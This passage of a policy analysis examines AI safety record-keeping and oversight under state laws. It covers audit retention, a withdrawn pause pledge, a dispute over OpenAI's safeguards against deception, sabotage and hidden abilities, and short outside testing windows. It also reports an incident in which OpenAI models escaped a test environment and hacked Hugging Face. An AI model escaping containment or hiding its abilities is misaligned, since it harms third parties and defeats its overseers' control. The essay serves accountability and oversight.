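| The date on which the developer set the pass mark | Only if the framework already contained it |
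| The number of attempts and discarded settings | No |
| The exact version tested | No, unless the developer volunteers it |
| The reason for a missing detail | Only if the developer redacted it |

An Illinois auditor can also ask for other records reasonably necessary to decide whether a developer followed its framework, which could include run logs, internal messages and draft reports. But this access is useful only if the developer has kept those records, and the act does not list any that it must keep. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect dangerous information, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions. The act does not require auditors to keep their working papers either.

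The unredacted parts of a release report and the audit report have different retention periods. If a model came out in January 2028 and was still in use in January 2036, the developer could have discarded the unredacted parts of its release report in 2033 but would have to keep the audit report until at least 2041. An auditor in 2036 could read an earlier auditor's conclusion but perhaps not the evidence for it. Keeping the protocol, logs and model identifier as long as the audit report would be simpler. A hash of the weights could serve as the identifier, although linking it to the model that customers use requires the methods described earlier.

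The audit also covers only compliance, so a developer could pass it with weak tests and a generous threshold.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers can also withdraw a promise openly. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Dated copies of both versions show which promise applied on a given day and which models Anthropic released under it. They prevent Anthropic from plausibly claiming that the newer text had always applied, and critics from applying the old pledge to a later release. If the company had simply edited a web page, people might have argued about what it had promised instead of the more useful question of whether the change was justified.

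But the history did not prevent the change. A pledge to pause matters only in the rare situation it covers, so if the company can withdraw it as that situation approaches, the pledge is a much weaker assurance than it seems. Being able to read the old version did not help people who had relied on the pledge, such as an employee who joined because of it. On the other hand, a company that could never revise a pledge would probably make fewer of them, and some old commitments turn out to be mistaken.

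A version history also shows when a company published a change, but not what the company knew when it decided on the change. For example, readers can compare the definitions of the CB-2 threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.3 of the same policy, but they cannot tell which test results Anthropic had seen when it wrote the later one. Zhou and Yu's blindness declaration would help if each new version listed the models in training or testing and the results already known. The company could also judge any model already in testing under both versions.

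SB 53 might not apply to such a change. A developer can keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under the law, and the 30-day rule would then cover only the framework. If the pledge is in the framework, the developer can still remove it, but has to publish a justification. Until it makes the change, it has to comply with the pledge.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the allegation and the company's reply but does not mention a formal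 complaint.

The dispute is over when OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to the Midas Project, a "high" cybersecurity rating is enough to trigger them, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

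| | Condition for the extra safeguards | Required for GPT-5.3-Codex? |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | High cyber risk | Yes |
| OpenAI's reading | High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | No, if OpenAI's assessment of autonomy is right |

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. The clarification was therefore published at the same time as the conclusion that depended on it. OpenAI may have read the framework this way all along, but the published record isn't enough to confirm that. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the original wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have admitted the departure or updated its plan before the release.

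OpenAI's reading also leaves the company to choose how to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes the choice of tests and pass marks important, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's definition.

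The Midas Project's strongest point is that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and OpenAI's concession supports it. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court would have to interpret the framework and might accept a reasonable reading made in good faith. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a dated note before the final tests that explained how it read the rule, which substitute tests it would use, and which scores would count as long-range autonomy.

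No official finding on the allegation appears to have followed. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a different matter, the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks earlier, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) had announced a demand for more information. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the lawsuit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The reported claims do not involve SB 53 or the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

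The suit is still relevant to safety records because Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he challenges. Such an order could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about its response. Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escapes while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight. Dated records of the controls and alerts would help show which side is right.

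One of the two models involved in the incident was not public, so SB 53, which requires a transparency report at release, would not yet have required one for it.

### How long outside testers had

Outside testers often receive a model only days before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. AI did the research for the list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also omits releases with no disclosed period, so it may not be representative.

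| Model and release | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
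| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most risks and methods of evaluation. All the periods in the table are shorter. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the suggested period.

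A tester with three days of access can carry out an existing plan but has little time to write, test and correct a new one. Freezing the questions, scoring code and exclusions before access begins is therefore even more important. The tester also has little time to adapt old prompts to the new model, so a claim based on such a test should report the length of access with the result.

Some work cannot be prepared in advance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, before the 5 February release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was more informative than a rushed assessment would have been, but it left readers without a result.

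The state laws set no minimum period for outside evaluation. They require a developer to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and a developer might try to meet this requirement by just naming them. A more useful summary would give the dates of access, the version tested and any plan the evaluators froze beforehand.

A four-week test of the final model could delay a release by four weeks, which developers will resist. They can avoid the delay by sharing an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it gave METR seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. They would then need to show that later training had not made the model more dangerous, or repeat the most important tests on the final version.
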